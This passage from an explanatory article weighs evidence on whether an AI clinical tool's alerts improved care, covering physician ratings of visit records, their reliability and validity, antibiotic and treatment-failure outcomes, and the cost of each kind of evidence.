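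Officers also didn't always act on the red alerts. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed only 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly. In the first study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The trial added no such incentives. Some officers in its comparison group had probably used the tool in the first study, which ended four days before the trial began, and may have kept habits they learned from the tool. Both factors would make the tool's effect look smaller.

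Other results from the trial give more reason to doubt the ratings. If diagnosis and treatment improved, how clinicians handled common conditions should reflect some of that improvement. But 76% of feverish patients in the group with the tool received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool made slightly fewer new diagnoses of high blood pressure among adults (4.7% against 5.5%), and the diagnosis of malnutrition in children hardly changed. Some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics did move in the expected direction, falling by about 15 cents per patient, compared with four cents for running the model. But the researchers chose that comparison after the trial, and the saving could come from cheaper antibiotics as well as fewer prescriptions.

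The evidence is consistent with the tool having improved notes a good deal and patient care somewhat less. It doesn't show that the ratings were wrong or that patients benefited.

### Reliability, validity and benefit

Reliability is how consistently reviewers rate the same output, and validity is how well their ratings track what the team wants to measure, such as the quality of care. Neither guarantees that patients do better. Ten physicians who read the same incomplete note might agree perfectly and all miss a heart defect. Ratings can also be valid without patients visibly doing better, because many coughs clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

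Researchers can test the validity of ratings directly by checking whether patients fared worse after visits that reviewers rated badly. Korom and colleagues did this with one outcome, whether patients sought care elsewhere, and found the opposite. Of the patients whose medicines physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were judged appropriate. Patients probably looked for another clinic when they didn't get the medicine they wanted. For example, a parent who hoped for an antibiotic may leave dissatisfied with good advice about a cold.

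Outcomes therefore need checking as well as ratings. The first study also asked patients after eight days whether they felt better. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they did not, against 4.3% in the group without it, but the difference could be due to chance and only 39% of patients answered. The trial lost contact with only about 1% of patients, but its definition of failure includes those who came back with unresolved symptoms, some of whom may have wanted an antibiotic they didn't need. A tool that discouraged needless antibiotics could therefore look less effective than it was.

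### The price of each kind of evidence

The estimates below assume ten minutes per rating and five minutes per phone call. They leave out the cost of managing the studies.

| Evidence | What it tests | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second ratings of 1,387 visits | Reliability | about 230 physician-hours | done alongside the other ratings |
| All ratings in the first study | Whether the records improved | about 1,200 physician-hours | 3 months from last visit to publication |
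| The trial | Large changes in treatment failure | about 1,600 hours of calls, plus expert review | 11 months from last enrolment to publication |
| A trial of 139,000 patients | Modest changes in treatment failure | about 23,000 hours of calls, plus expert review | over 3 years of enrolment at the trial's pace |

By the time the largest trial finished, Penda would probably have replaced the model several times. Ratings are fast enough to test each new version, so it would help to know how far to trust the ratings.

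The existing trial could provide a cheaper check. Physicians who don't know the outcomes could rate the original records of the 196 treatment failures and of 400 similar patients who recovered. At ten minutes each, this would take about 100 hours and cost $15,000. If the ratings are valid, the physicians should find more errors in the visits that ended in failure. The comparison should leave out events that count as failures only because an expert judged the prescription or diagnosis wrong, since those outcomes rest on the same kind of judgment as the ratings. It would also have to match patients carefully, because sicker patients are harder to treat and more likely to get worse.

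Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the scores and outcomes for the 2,000 visits that the panel rated. Those visits will probably include only about 40 treatment failures, which is enough to show whether treatment fails twice as often after badly rated visits as after the rest, but too few to detect a much smaller difference.
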